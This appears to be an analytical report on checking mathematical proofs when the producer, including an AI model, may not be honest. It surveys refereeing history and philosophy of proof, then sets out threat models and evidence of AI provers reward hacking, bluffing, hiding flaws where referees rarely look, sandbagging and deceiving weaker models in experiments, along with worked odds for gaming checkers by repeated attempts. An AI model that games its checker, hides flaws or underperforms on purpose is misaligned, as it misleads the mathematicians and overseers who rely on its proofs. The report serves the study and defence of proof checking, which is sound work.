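# Checking mathematical proofs when the producer may not be acting in good faith

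## How mathematicians have checked proofs, and why they could assume honest error

A mathematical proof is an argument that leads from statements its readers already accept, by steps they can follow, to a new statement called the theorem. Checking a proof means deciding whether the steps do lead to the theorem. For most of the history of mathematics, people wrote proofs and other people checked them. AI systems now write proofs too, and some also check them. In this report, the producer is the person or AI system that supplies a proof, and the checker is the human referee, AI model or program that judges it.

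Mathematicians developed their checking habits on the assumption that errors would be honest, meaning that the producer did not intend them and would correct them if shown. They therefore look for the places where a competent person might slip. If the producer wants a flawed argument accepted, a checker also has to worry about places where nobody would slip by accident. For centuries hardly anyone had reason to ask how much of the old practice depends on the producer's honesty, so the answer is not obvious.

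### Informal proofs, formal proofs and their checkers

Nearly all published proofs are informal, meaning that they are written in ordinary mathematical prose and leave routine steps to the reader. For example, to prove informally that two even numbers add up to an even number, a mathematician writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and notes that their sum is 2(m + n). The reader supplies the definition of "even" and the rule of arithmetic that allows the 2 to be factored out. Research papers do the same on a larger scale, with phrases like "it is easy to see that", because full detail would obscure the idea. Mathematicians differ in what they consider routine, and a step that one calls obvious may take another months to prove.

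The main human check on a proof is refereeing. A journal editor sends the paper to an expert, often only one, who knows the author's name but stays anonymous. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, studied how referees work, using 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, and more than 100 referee reports and letters. Referees seldom check a proof line by line. They concentrate on the key places where they expect trouble and on passages that look suspicious. They rarely find a clear mistake. More often they find a step they cannot follow and ask about it, and the author fills the gap or occasionally withdraws the paper.

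For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) asked 27 journal editors what they expected of referees, and 13 replied. Six wanted referees to check every proof in detail, and five settled for some of the proofs. On average, the editors thought that about 52% of referees did a good job of checking correctness. The sample is small, though editors have little reason to criticize their own journals. Geist and colleagues also measured how far referees agree with one another, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One mathematics conference reached 0.78 and seven conferences in theoretical computer science fell between 0.20 and 0.56, while two neuroscience journals and two information-science conferences averaged 0.13. Referees in deductive fields therefore seem to be responding to something in the papers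 they review. But two referees who miss the same subtle flaw also agree, so these figures don't show how accurate referees are.

In a formal proof, the author writes the statement and every step in an artificial language with fixed rules, so that a program can check each step mechanically. The formal version of the even-number example has to define "even", name m + n as the number whose double is the sum, and cite the arithmetical rule. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly called Coq) or Isabelle. *Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky, 2014) dates one early system, Automath, to 1968.

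Most of the code in a proof assistant helps the user. It searches for useful lemmas (smaller results used to prove the theorem), fills in tedious steps and displays what remains to prove. Every step it proposes must pass through the kernel, a comparatively small program that checks the step against the rules of logic. A bug in the helper code can therefore waste the user's time, but it should not get a false theorem accepted. Kernels have had bugs too, and a bug there could let a false theorem through.

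The newest producers are large language models, programs with billions of adjustable numbers that generate text a fragment at a time. Developers first fit a model to a vast body of writing, including mathematics, then use rewards to train it to write better proofs. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores each one, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a proof assistant, a comparison with a known answer, or another AI model that marks the prose. Over many problems, the model gets better at producing whatever scores well, which is mostly correct mathematics. But if the grader overlooks some kind of flaw, training doesn't discourage that flaw and may make it more common. This optimisation against the checker can happen without anyone intending it.

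### How errors got in, and who found them

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. In the hard case, one country is still blank and its five neighbours already use all four colours. Kempe freed a colour by swapping two colours along a connected chain of countries, and where one swap was not enough he made two. Each swap is valid on its own, but in 1890 Percy Heawood drew a map on which the first swap prevents the second from working. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) notes, in a list of errors by eminent people, that the proof had stood for eleven years. Kempe conceded at once and said that he could not repair it, though Heawood used what remained of the argument to prove that five colours suffice. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour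 theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, and a formal proof followed in 2005.

Italian algebraic geometry, the study of curves and surfaces defined by polynomial equations, was messier. In the decades around 1900, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and their colleagues developed the theory of surfaces, relying on intuition where they lacked adequate definitions. Much of what they claimed was right, but some of it was badly wrong. In 1934 Severi asserted that a certain space attached to any algebraic surface has finitely many dimensions, which David Mumford showed only in 1968 to be false for a large class of surfaces. In 1946 Severi gave a formula for the greatest number of nodes, a simple kind of sharp point, on a surface of given degree. For degree 6 the formula gives 52, but the true maximum is 65.

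The Italians did not always cooperate. In 1921 Severi found a gap in Enriques's proof of one of his central theorems. The two quarrelled about it in public for years, and Enriques tried to repair the proof for the rest of his life. He was stubborn, but he evidently believed the theorem. Later geometers, chiefly Oscar Zariski and André Weil, sorted the true results from the false by rebuilding the subject on algebraic definitions.

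Kempe's readers can be partly excused, because his error was subtle and few people worked on the problem, but many expert readers also missed an error by Vladimir Voevodsky. Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, described his mistakes in the newsletter of the Institute for Advanced Study (2014). In 1999–2000 he lectured on a paper he had written in 1992–93, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. During these lectures Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma was false as stated. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars and built on it since 1993, and none had noticed. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for the applications and published the corrected argument in 2006. He concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail".

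Another of his errors lasted longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson circulated a counterexample to the main result of a paper that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published in 1989. Simpson could not say where their proof went wrong, so either side might have been mistaken. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody challenged the two men about it. Although both were honest and the counterexample had been public for fifteen years, Voevodsky believed the result until the autumn of 2013.

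Refereeing worked for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power. Wiles announced his proof in June 1993. Two referees spent a summer on the manuscript and, by the account that Greiffenhagen cites, emailed Wiles questions daily. By September it was clear that one step had a serious gap. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* says that a reviewer found the gap and that repairing it took about another year. The corrected proof appeared in 1995. The error lasted months rather than decades, in good part because Wiles kept answering the referees' questions until he reached one he could not answer.

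Referees could not finish checking a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the familiar pyramid of oranges. Wu-Yi Hsiang published a claimed proof in 1993. Specialists judged it incomplete, and he defended it in print. Thomas Hales announced another in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees, who reported after some years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it completely. The journal eventually accepted only the part that did not depend on the computer, as Easwaran noted in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009).

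Hales wanted more certainty than the referees' 99%. He started a project to write out the whole argument, including the calculations, as a formal proof, and completed it with a large group of collaborators in 2014. He was an exceptionally cooperative producer, and spent more than a decade addressing the remaining doubt even though the referees had found no fatal error and thought the proof was very probably correct.

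### What rigour was for

Mathematicians have raised their standards of proof several times, for documented reasons. In 1806 André-Marie Ampère claimed to prove that a continuous function, roughly one whose graph has no breaks, has a definite slope at most points, but he never said exactly what he meant by a function. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a continuous function that has no slope anywhere. In 1851 Bernhard Riemann relied on a principle about when a certain quantity attains its minimum. Weierstrass gave a counterexample to one version of it in 1870, and David Hilbert stated and proved a correct version in 1900. In 1899 Hilbert had also written down the assumptions that Euclid used without stating, for instance that certain lines and circles meet.

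Ampère and Riemann made honest mistakes because their concepts were too imprecise for them or their readers to see the exceptions. Mathematicians responded by sharpening definitions and stating more of their assumptions, and later did the same for Italian geometry. Voevodsky turned to proof assistants for a similar reason, asking who would make sure that he had not forgotten something. Sharper definitions also make deliberate deception harder, but only as a side effect. Mathematicians did not develop their standard for an acceptable informal proof by asking how someone might write a false proof that met it.

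### Why good faith was a reasonable guess

To fake a proof of a hard theorem, a person would have to write dozens of pages in which a specialist, who knows where such arguments usually fail, sees no step that looks wrong. Someone who can do that can probably do real mathematics, which offers better rewards and less risk.

An author who publishes a false theorem risks being found out later. If the theorem is interesting, other mathematicians use it, and eventually something they derive from it contradicts something they know. Most of the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed accepted that referees would miss some mistakes, and trusted the community to find the ones in important papers. The author's reputation can then suffer, and referees take reputation into account. They count a good record only in the areas where the author earned it, and an author who habitually writes sloppy papers gets a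 bad one. An editor in the survey by Geist and colleagues wrote that almost nothing needs checking if the author is well known, because it is then the author's concern to submit a correct paper, but insisted on checking everything when a less known author submits good results.

Honest authors also do part of the checker's work by marking passages as sketches, saying which lemma worries them and answering questions. If they say that Lemma 4 is the delicate point, a referee can concentrate on it. This advice is useful only if they would also have pointed out Lemma 9 had that been the delicate one.

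Assuming honest error was a sensible policy for a journal with one overworked referee per paper. But the reasons for it concerned the producer's career, reputation and the effort needed to fake a proof, not the proof itself. The quality of the prose was also a clue about the producer. Terence Tao told Live Science that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly, and that AI has made that signal unreliable.

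### Does the reader have to trust the author?

Philosophers have argued over whether mathematics needs this trust at all. Kenny Easwaran makes the clearest case that it does not, in a reply to Don Fallis. Fallis had pointed out that mathematicians accept proofs with gaps, and proofs so long that they almost certainly contain mistakes, but reject probabilistic proofs, even though their chance of error can be made as small as we like. He saw no good epistemic reason for the difference.

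His favourite example was a test, due to Gary Miller and Michael Rabin, for whether a large number N is prime. For any smaller number a there is a quick calculation that may expose N as composite, that is, not prime. If N is prime, no choice of a exposes it. If N is composite, at least three quarters of the choices do. So pick k values of a at random and run the calculation for each. A composite N survives them all with probability at most

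(1/4)^k,

which for k = 20 is less than one in a trillion. Computer scientists would say that the test has completeness, since it accepts every true claim that a number is prime, and soundness up to a small probability, since it rarely accepts a false one.

Easwaran considered what happens when one person runs the test and another reads the results. Suppose the author publishes 100 values of a, none of which shows that N is composite. The reader can repeat all 100 calculations and find them correct, but still have little reason to believe that N is prime. Up to a quarter of the possible values fail to expose a composite number, so for a large N a dishonest author has a huge number of such values to choose from. A fixed public list of values does not always help, because an author who needs only some prime from a large set can search the set for a composite number that no value on the list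 exposes. The test's soundness depends on the values being chosen at random, and the reader has only the author's word that they were.

If each step of a deductive proof convinces the reader when she considers it, it doesn't matter how the author found the steps, so she can learn from someone she does not trust. Easwaran calls this property transferability: a relevant expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps in the text. He argues that mathematicians require it of published proofs, but leaves open whether they should. *Deductive proofs* (2012), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, connects transferability with the idea of a proof as an argument with a "built-in opponent", which describes well what a suspicious reader would want.

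Jackson (2009) disputes the argument about random tests in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, holding that parts of Easwaran's definition do not suit the question and that randomised arguments also transfer under any suitable definition. Fallis replied in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that the community's goals do matter, but that transferability does not explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely. Another objection is that the reader can rerun the test with her own random numbers. Easwaran answers that this gives her new evidence rather than the author's proof. That may be right about the word "proof", but a reader who doubts the author will hardly care whose evidence it is if she picked the random numbers herself.

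Transferability has a more serious weakness than the dispute over randomness. Easwaran allows a proof to have gaps if experts can look at them and still be convinced. He adds that the steps should be valid as well as convincing, and he knows that whole communities have been wrong about this, as analysts arguably were in the early nineteenth century. An expert can therefore come to believe a theorem from the text of a transferable proof alone, but transferability doesn't protect against a text that convinces experts by mistake, as Kempe's flawed proof did for eleven years, or by design.

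In two essays, from 1985 and 1991, John Hardwig argued that researchers know much of what they know because someone else has the evidence, and that they could not replace this dependence by checking everything themselves. On his view, an expert's character is part of the evidence, because anyone who relies on the expert's word must take the expert to be truthful as well as competent, conscientious about the work, and a fair judge of the limits of his or her own knowledge.

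Geist and colleagues find that many mathematicians treat published theorems as black boxes, so each theorem they use depends on the refereeing of every paper behind it. They quote Hales on a 1,728-page preprint by Frederick Almgren. Hales guessed that he would be lucky to work through the proof in a year, and he wondered whether the "stellar reputations" of author and editors should be enough for him to cite it. Such reliance can fail without anyone lying, as it did with the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry whose proof fills about 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but he had been misinformed about one large case. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published the missing part in 2004.

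Easwaran concedes much of this. He says that mathematicians take results from outside their speciality on trust, and that everyone may have to take some part of an exceptionally long proof on trust. But he claims that no particular step has to be taken on trust, because some expert could check it. Hardwig, and Geist and colleagues, describe what people do, so their accounts contradict his less than it first appears. Still, being able to check a step protects nobody until someone checks it, and when the producer's honesty is in question, someone has to find the time to do that. The philosophy of testimony offers little help there. Geist and colleagues, following a survey by Jonathan Adler, introduce its problems through simple exchanges with "little or no motivation to deceive".

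De Millo and colleagues instead attribute the reliability of proofs to what happens after they are written. They describe a proof as a message that its author tries out on colleagues, then circulates as a draft, then submits to referees. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. Mathematicians become more confident in the theorem as it survives these uses. In this account, other mathematicians correct the errors, and formal logic plays little part.

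This describes the history well, but De Millo and colleagues themselves report limits to the process. They cite Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year and add that most are ignored. The process does nothing for a theorem that nobody reads. They also describe an American and a Japanese team of topologists that announced contradictory results about the same object. The teams exchanged proofs, and although each had every motive to find the other's mistake, neither could. A third group then obtained a new proof that agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese team went back to reconsider its result. Mathematicians therefore learned which answer was probably right, but nobody had found the faulty step.

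De Millo and colleagues argued that formal verification of computer programs was bound to fail because nobody reads such proofs, so no social process can work on them. A note on *Letter to the Editor*, a 1979 reply in the same journal, grants that they made excellent observations but says that they drew the wrong conclusions about verification. At least in mathematics, later events have counted against their argument. Hales turned to a formal proof because the social process had stalled at 99% certainty, and by 2014 Voevodsky was doing his own mathematics in a proof assistant.

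### Exceptions

The best-known deception in the history of mathematics may be one that Archimedes confessed to. He used to send theorems to colleagues in Alexandria without proofs, so that they could look for the proofs themselves. In the preface to *On Spirals*, in the third century BC, he admits that two of these theorems were false. He says he included them to expose people who claim to discover everything but produce no proofs, since such people would now have claimed to discover the impossible. We have only his word that he planned this, and it may have been an honest mistake that he explained away afterwards. Either way, a colleague who insisted on a proof before believing the theorems would not have been misled.

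Mathematicians are more used to dealing with cranks. By 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris had received so many claimed solutions to the classical problems of squaring the circle, trisecting the angle and doubling the cube that it announced it would examine no more of them. Most cranks are sincere, but they lack the other part of honest error, a readiness to give up a mistake when shown it. Mathematicians have usually responded by no longer reading their proofs, which does little harm as long as the bad proofs look bad. De Millo and colleagues observe that the theorems the community later discredits are seldom the work of crackpots.

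Fraud for gain does exist in mathematics. In 2025 a working group of the International Mathematical Union and the International Council for Industrial and Applied Mathematics published a report describing firms that sell papers and authorships, journals that print nearly anything for a fee, and circles of authors who cite one another to climb the rankings. Clarivate, which publishes a yearly list of highly cited researchers, had already left mathematics off the list in 2023 because of such manipulation. The people who do this mostly fake the record around the mathematics, meaning who wrote it, whether anyone refereed it, and how many others found it useful. They have little need to get a false proof of a hard theorem past an expert, and good reason not to try, since a famous theorem attracts readers who could find the error.

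## Deciding what kind of producer one is dealing with

By the end of 2025, amateurs, professional mathematicians and AI systems were all producing Lean proofs of new results. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, complained that Lean had no clear notion of correctness for "adversarial situations (like a crank or an AI proof)". Timothy Chow replied in the same online discussion by describing three kinds of adversary. The first is a nation state that wants others to trust its strange new cryptographic design and has almost unlimited resources and expertise. The second is an AI model, which may have no malice but still be good at smooth talking and at exploiting subtle bugs. The third is a person who refuses to admit that they might be wrong. Chow thought it usually unrealistic to defend against all of them, and advised stating the threat model, a computer security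 term for a description of which attackers a defence should withstand and what they can do.

Chow's kinds of producer differ in resources and temperament. A checker also needs to know whether the producer is aware of the flaws, where the flaws are likely to be, and what happens after someone points one out. The answers distinguish honest error, optimisation against the checker, strategic deception and sandbagging, though the same producer can fall under more than one of these.

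### The four cases

A producer who makes an honest error doesn't know about the flaw. Flaws tend to lie where the work was hard for the producer, which for a human author is roughly where a specialist would look. An AI model may slip in places where a human wouldn't, for instance by citing a real paper for a theorem it doesn't contain. An honest producer who sees the flaw repairs the proof or withdraws it. Chow's person who won't admit error is just as unaware of the flaw but does neither. It can be hard to guess which kind a producer is. Chow mentioned Lew Gordeev and Edward Haeusler, who claim to have proved that two important classes of computational problems, NP and PSPACE, are the same. He did not expect the proof to be correct, but he thought Haeusler might concede if Lean kept rejecting it.

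Optimisation against the checker also requires no knowledge of the flaw, but it leaves flaws where that checker misses them, so running the same checker again will find few of them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) isolates this mechanism in a small experiment. A language model had to convert six digits into a twelve-digit answer, and the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the first ten wrong. An answer with the right ending but earlier errors earned the same reward as a correct one, so the reward did not favour doing the conversion.

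A mathematician who learns of such a flaw can use the information to repair the proof. But if the developer updates the checker to catch it and trains the model again, the model learns to avoid that flaw, and any that remain are ones the improved checker also misses. The result may be a better prover, one whose errors are harder to find, or both.

A producer engaged in strategic deception believes the argument is flawed and presents it anyway. The best place to hide the flaw is where the producer expects nobody to look, perhaps in a routine lemma on page 30 rather than in the step everyone knows is difficult. If a referee finds it, the producer may offer a repair that moves the problem elsewhere. The producer also learns something from each rejection about what the referee notices. Chow's nation state is the best-equipped producer of this kind.

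A producer that sandbags holds something back, such as a proof it could have found, a counterexample, or an error it noticed in a proof it was reviewing. Every line it does write may be correct. If a referee asks for the missing piece, the producer may supply it, or may say that it can't, as an honest but less capable producer would. None of Chow's three adversaries sandbags, since all of them are trying to get a claim accepted.

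It is not always clear whether an AI model "knows" that its proof is flawed. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary prose. They found that a model can recognise flaws it overlooked while writing if it verifies the finished solution as a separate task. They suggest that training may have rewarded guessing or bluffing, or that the model's long working notes may lend misleading support to a wrong solution. A flaw caused by misleading notes would be an honest error, whereas one caused by bluffing would be a product of optimisation, and close to deception if the model had registered the flaw as it wrote. A reader who has only the finished proof can't tell which of these happened.

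### What repeated attempts do to an accepted proof

A worked example shows how much can go wrong without any deception. Suppose a checker passes every correct proof and 1% of wrong ones. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance the producer can prove a given claim, in which case it submits a correct proof at once. Otherwise the claim is false or too hard for the producer, and every proof it submits is wrong.

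If the producer gets one attempt per claim, then out of 1,000 claims the checker passes 300 right proofs and 7 of the 700 wrong ones. The chance that an accepted proof is right is

300 / 307 ≈ 98%.

Now let the producer make up to 300 attempts at each claim and show only the one that passes. Each wrong attempt fails with probability 0.99. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 wrong proofs gets through is

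1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

Of the 700 claims that the producer cannot prove, about 666 now end with an accepted proof. The 300 right proofs are still there, so the chance that an accepted proof is right is

300 / 966 ≈ 31%.

The reader started at 30% and has learned almost nothing from the acceptance.

| Attempts allowed per claim | Chance that a wrong proof gets through | Chance that an accepted proof is right |
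|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 98% |
| 10 | 10% | 82% |
| 100 | 63% | 40% |
| 300 | 95% | 31% |

To get back to 98% with 300 attempts, the checker would have to pass only about one wrong proof in 30,000.

The producer need not intend any of this. A program that tries again after each rejection and stops at the first acceptance has the same effect, and so does a large enough group of sincere people. If 300 amateurs each submit one wrong proof of the same famous conjecture, the referees face the same odds as with one machine that tries 300 times. The odds depend on the number of attempts per claim. If a producer instead makes one attempt at each of 300 different claims, the reader can still be 98% confident in each proof that passes.

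The calculation also applies only to someone who relies on the checker's verdict, not to a reader who correctly follows every step herself. But a human reader can make mistakes too, and anyone who shows her enough versions of a proof will eventually find one she wrongly accepts.

### Which assumptions carry the example

The example assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently, but real attempts often share errors. If all 300 attempts contain the same flaw and the checker always gives that flaw the same verdict, 300 attempts are no more likely to get a wrong proof accepted than one, and the chance that an accepted proof is right stays at 98%. In an intermediate case, the checker has a blind spot covering a tenth of the claims, where it passes 10% of wrong proofs, and it passes none elsewhere. Its average rate is still 1%. With 300 attempts per claim, it will almost certainly accept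 a wrong proof for each of the 70 unprovable claims in the blind spot, and it will accept none for the other 630. The chance that an accepted proof is right is then 300/370, or about 81%.

Shared errors among the attempts make acceptance more informative, at least on average, than a calculation that assumes independence suggests, while shared errors among the checks make it less informative. If a second check erred independently of the first, a wrong proof would pass both once in 10,000 times, and after 300 attempts an accepted proof would still be right about 94% of the time. A second check that makes the same mistakes as the first adds nothing. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, each judged by eight AI models. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight.

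The example also attaches the 30% to the claims and not to the attempts, which matters more than it may seem. Iyengar derives an exact formula for choosing among accepted attempts at a single problem. If each attempt is right with probability p, and the checker passes right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, an accepted answer is right with probability

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)),

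however many attempts there were. Suppose the producer had a fresh 30% chance of being right at every attempt on every claim. With t = 1 and f = 0.01, the formula gives 98% after one attempt and 98% after 300. Repetition does harm only because claims differ. The producer soon proves the ones it can prove and stops, while on the others it goes on producing wrong proofs until one passes.

Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. In Iyengar's data, a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved competition problems 27% of the time on average, but its success rate was close to zero on 44 of the 128 problems. More attempts at those 44 mostly give the checker more chances to make a mistake.

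The 1% figure is realistic for a strict checker, but loosening the acceptance rule can raise it sharply. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) tested AI models that mark proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The strict rule passed about 1% of incorrect proofs, and lowering the threshold to 14 favourable judgements out of 16 raised this to 17%. At 17%, 16 independent attempts give a producer about the same chance of getting an incorrect proof accepted as 300 attempts at 1%. The strict panel accepted 25 proofs, and an independent jury gave 23 of them full marks. In that system, accepting an incorrect proof ends the search on that problem, while a correct proof that the panel rejects usually stays in contention.

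The rate at which a checker passes wrong answers also depends on the producer, so one can't measure it once and apply it to all of them. Iyengar compared 17 language models on programming tasks, using a fixed set of tests as the checker and a larger set to determine which programs were correct. The smaller set passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. A better producer makes fewer mistakes, but a simple test may miss a larger share of them.

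A human author who submits one paper under her own name is close to the honest-error case by all these measures. She may have thrown away dozens of drafts, but she did so because she thought they were wrong, not because a referee had rejected them. She sees few referee reports on any one theorem, so she has little chance to learn what referees miss, and her name stays on the paper if the theorem turns out to be false. Authors do send rejected papers elsewhere, but even if one sent the same wrong proof to five journals, each with an independent 1% chance of passing it, an accepted proof would still be right about 90% of the time, which is lower than 98% but far above 31%.

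### How strong the evidence is for present AI systems

Error is well documented. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia in December 2025 on 700 of Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. Aletheia, which includes an AI verifier, returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of them answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. (It is a coincidence that 63 out of 200 is close to the 31% in the worked example.) Google DeepMind had a substantially stronger model by the following month, so the error rate is out of date, but it shows that most of the solutions a system's own verifier passes can be wrong.

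The other 50 technically correct solutions are harder to classify. The report on Aletheia's design says that the system tends to interpret ambiguous questions in whichever way is easiest to answer, and links this to reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. The report on the Erdős problems gives a more innocent explanation for most of the trouble: nobody had told Aletheia which definitions the database used. Both may be true. Aletheia also often admits failure, which one wouldn't expect from a pure bluffer. On FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians chose for testing AI systems, it offered no solution to four.

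Researchers have documented models optimising against the checker in training, though the clearest measurements concern short answers rather than research proofs. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues found that a model's score on science questions fell from 0.830 to 0.404 once the AI judge stopped giving credit for merely claiming to have met the criteria. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that when a model was trained on school mathematics against a small AI judge, the judge's scores kept rising after the model's real accuracy had peaked. An AI prover has also exploited a bug in Lean, so formal proofs are not exempt. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites a study in which training on human feedback made models more persuasive, so that people accepted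 wrong answers more often.

Some models reach correct answers to science questions by guessing and then checking the guess, and the causes of this behavior are less certain than its effects. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that it comes from training that rewards only the final answer, since guessing then always beats giving up, and an answer found by search earns the same reward as one the model derived. This is plausible, but the paper claims no causal evidence and suggests a controlled training experiment to test it.

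Most of the evidence on strategic deception comes from tests in which someone told the model to deceive. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), one AI model was given the correct answer to a difficult multiple-choice science question and told to defend a wrong one. A second, weaker model questioned it without knowing about the instruction. The weaker model accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs when the deceiver simply argued for a plausible option, and in 18 of 198 when it used a more strategic approach, a difference small enough to be chance. A model can therefore sometimes deceive another model when told to, but the test didn't measure how often models deceive without being told to, and it used science questions rather than proofs.

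Optimisation might lead to deception. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), another survey, cites research suggesting that models which learn to exploit rewards in training may go on to more serious misbehaviour, including sabotage. If so, a developer who tolerates small exploits because nobody intended them may be training a model to behave worse. Evidence about sandbagging also comes mostly from experiments in which researchers instructed or trained models to underperform. When Aletheia offers no solution to a FirstProof problem, by far the most likely reason is that it couldn't find one.

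### Is it fair to call a model an adversary?

Given this evidence, one can object to the word "adversarial" because it suggests that a model wants to mislead its readers, which nobody has shown for most wrong AI proofs. The word can also lead checkers to look for sabotage when the usual problem is an ordinary mistake or a misread question. Rute himself worried that he was focusing too much on adversarial situations, which had rarely come up. The cranks he knew of couldn't get Lean to accept their files, and legitimate users seemed to be using it correctly.

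A worst-case assumption concerns what a check guarantees and implies nothing about the producer's character. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, works even on a composite number that an enemy carefully picked, as long as the person running it picks the random values herself. She can rely on it without accusing anyone. Elliot Glazer similarly replied to Chow that his interest in absolutely secure verification did not depend on the threat of a state trying to deceive him, because he wanted to determine what humans can know with the greatest possible certainty.

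Measured rates do not give this kind of guarantee. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that its results cover two specified strategies, not every prover that might adapt to the questioner. A third strategy might do much better. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, draws a practical rule from experience with AI proofs in economic theory: verification has to come from a source that the prover cannot satisfy by getting it to agree. Koren tried three ways of working on a single problem, and the result that looked most finished had been verified the least.

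The reply works best where a worst-case guarantee is available. For informal proofs, nobody has a checker that provably catches every flaw, so a referee has to make some assumptions about the producer. The objection is somewhat stronger here, because assuming deliberate sabotage adds a great deal of checking time, and there is little evidence that present systems engage in it. But dropping that assumption doesn't justify treating honest error as the default, because a model with no motives may still have produced its proof on the 300th attempt, after the earlier ones were rejected.

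Chow's advice is useful here because much of a threat model consists of facts that someone can look up. These include how many attempts the producer made at the claim, whether it saw the verdict each time, whether its developer trained it against this checker or one like it, and who chose which attempt to show. A referee could write that she assumed at most ten independent attempts against a checker that passes 1% of wrong proofs, and no deliberate concealment. Her acceptance would then raise the example's 30% starting chance to about 82%. If the developer later disclosed 300 attempts, everyone could see that her acceptance was much weaker evidence.

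## Reading the argument: which refereeing habits still work

After deciding what to assume about the producer, mathematicians referee a proof largely by habit. They consider who the author is and how well the paper reads, ask whether the main idea could work, and check the steps that look doubtful. They let the author write "it is easy to see", take cited theorems as given, and send gaps back for repair. These habits save much time when the author is competent and honest. In October 2026 mathematicians had to decide how far to rely on them for several hundred AI-written manuscripts at once.

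### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts contain the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. OpenAI sorted them into 372 families, each of which may contain a principal result together with its consequences, companion arguments or alternative proofs. Most results came from one fixed procedure, which used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average.

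Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. OpenAI also warned that some results without formal proofs might have problems.

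The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), relaying *Scientific American*, credits experts.

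OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts. According to an earlier report by Infobae, it repaired proofs, corrected claims, clarified hypotheses and dependencies, and fixed an outdated citation. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that several of the amended papers had contained mistakes that invalidated their results.

Three manuscripts out of 722 is 0.4%, and 17 is about 2.4%. These figures count only what people had found within about a day, and the true share of flawed manuscripts could be much higher. Infobae still reported three withdrawals on 29 November, but it relied on October coverage, so the number of errors known by December is unclear. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. His guess seems sensible,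 since *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checking tool found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints whose main conclusions survived.

None of these errors is evidence of deceit. Mathematicians often get signs wrong without noticing. OpenAI had warned that there might be errors, withdrew the three manuscripts within a day, and keeps earlier versions public. Nothing in the reports suggests that the model used a wrong sign to hide a flaw, though someone who wanted to hide one might well do so, because a wrong sign looks like an innocent mistake.

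### The author's name and the quality of the writing

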